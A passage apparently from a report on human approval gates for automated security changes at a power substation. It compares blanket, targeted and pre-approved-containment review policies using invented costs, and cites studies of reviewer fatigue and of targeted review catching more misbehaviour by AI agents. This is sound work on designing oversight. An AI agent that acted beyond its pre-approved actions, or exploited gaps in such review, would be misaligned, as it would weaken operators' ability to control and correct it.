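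The average delay can also be much longer than the typical one. If nine reviews take two days each and a tenth takes 182 because the plan gets lost, the average is 20 days. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source software, where a few very long patching times help explain a persistent backlog. A plant that tests the formula with its typical delay would miss most of the risk that delays add.

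Attackers can also respond to the policy. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) reviews game-theoretic models in which the attacker chooses a target based on what the defender protects. If attackers knew that utilities would leave a certain controller unpatched until October, the daily chance of an attack on it would probably rise above 0.02%.

Deaths and injuries should be left out of this calculation, because a high enough price on an outage could otherwise justify a small chance of killing someone. The utility should apply safety limits first and use the formula only to choose among the remaining options. Scerri and colleagues similarly let users forbid certain actions, whatever the expected benefit. Delay can also endanger people, for example if an attacker could change a chlorine dose. The plant may then have to stop the process or dose by hand until the reviewer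 decides.

Finally, nobody knows the inputs precisely. The table keeps the two losses and the review cost from the original case and changes the other three inputs.

| Inputs | Chance of harm | Catch rate | Daily attack chance | Break-even gate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable to the gate | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 5 hours |
| Original case | 5% | 60% | 0.02% | 29 days |
| Most favourable to the gate | 10% | 80% | 0.005% | 316 days |

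A range from five hours to ten months is too wide to set a deadline. But even with the least favourable inputs, the review prevents $4,000 of expected loss and costs $2,000, so it is worth doing if it can be completed during the wait for an outage.

### Three policies for the substation

The utility could apply the gate to all changes or only to some. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | What waits for a reviewer | What runs without one |
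|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Every plan | Nothing |
| Approve firmware and logic | New firmware and changes to the control program | Everything else, including firewall rules |
| Pre-approve containment | Everything that is not on the control room's list | Listed containment actions that the control room can reverse |

Earlier research suggests that the best policy may differ between utilities. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* found that some patching policies are never optimal and that the best choice among the others depends largely on the costs of preparation and disruption. In simulations by Ioannidis, Pym and Williams (*Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*), military organisations tended to install network patches on arrival because they were less sensitive to cost. Neither military nor financial organisations did so for users' own machines,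 where unscheduled patching was expensive.

The next table applies the formula to three changes at the substation, with invented inputs and a 60% catch rate.

| Change | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Review cost | Cost of waiting | Break-even gate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More network logging | 0.5% | $20,000 | $200 | Very low | None; the review never pays |
| Firewall rule during an attack | 2% | $500,000 | $500 | $100,000 an hour | About 3 minutes |
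| New firmware | 5% | $2 million | $2,000 | $2,000 a day | 29 days |

The best argument for requiring approval of every change is that it doesn't rely on the software to classify its own changes. A script labelled as a logging change might also restart a service, and a reviewer who reads every script might notice. The policy also suits a new system, because the utility has no record of the system's errors yet and can build one for each type of change by reading all the plans.

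Requiring a sign-off fails to lower the total risk when the reviewer has too little time. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that the cost of a review should include the extra waiting it causes for other work. If a reviewer can handle five plans a day and four arrive, each additional plan adds an average of five days of waiting, summed over all the plans in the queue. If 4.8 arrive, it adds 125 days. If every waiting plan left a flaw open at a cost of $2,000 a day, those 125 days would cost about $250,000, far more than reviewing the additional plan could save. The true figure would be lower, because many plans are waiting for an outage anyway.

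Requiring a sign-off for every fix may also wear down reviewers' attention. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a tiring reviewer let more dangerous actions through when sent every action than when sent a selection. Turan assumed that reliability falls with workload and did not measure it in people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which targeted review detected about 15% more misbehaviour by AI agents than blanket review, at the same rate of false alarms. It also warns that mandatory approval without exceptions can become unsafe when delay is the greater danger. The firewall rule in the table is such a case, since no reviewer will reliably answer within three minutes at night.

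**Requiring sign-off only for firmware and logic changes** reserves the reviewer's time for the changes that can do the most damage and are hardest to undo. Most of these changes have to wait for an outage anyway, so the review often adds no delay. With fewer requests, the reviewer also has time to read the script and test results. Decisions might also become more consistent. *Towards Automated Security Vulnerability and Patch Management for Power Grid Operations*, a research project with three electric utilities, found that people's decisions on medium-risk vulnerabilities were inconsistent.

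This policy is weak because the type of change does not reliably predict its consequences. It would have let the update that shut down the Hatch reactor run without review, and it would let software isolate the substation controller. It is reasonable only if the utility has mapped its dependencies and the software cannot change the control room's connection without permission.

Approving containment in advance lets the software respond to an attack within seconds. If containment works, the reviewer also has much longer to consider the firmware, up to 290 days in the earlier example.

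A common rule for AI agents is close to this policy. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent consults a person when its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. At the substation, the rule would need a fourth condition, because even a reversible action there can do lasting harm.

False alarms also weaken the case for responding automatically, because the $100,000 hourly cost of waiting assumes that the attack is real. If only one alarm in 20 is real, the expected cost falls to $5,000 an hour, and the break-even delay for the firewall rule rises from three minutes to a little over an hour. An operator on duty can usually answer within an hour, so when alarms are this unreliable, the software should get approval first. An attacker who knew about the automatic response could also trigger it to disrupt the substation.

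With the invented numbers here, pre-approving containment is the best of the three options for the substation if the alarms are reliable and every listed action leaves the control room's link intact. The utility could improve it by adding routine logging changes to the list, since reviewing them adds more risk than it removes. If the utility can't meet both conditions, it should have the operator on duty approve containment and send the firmware plan to the reviewer while it waits for an outage.
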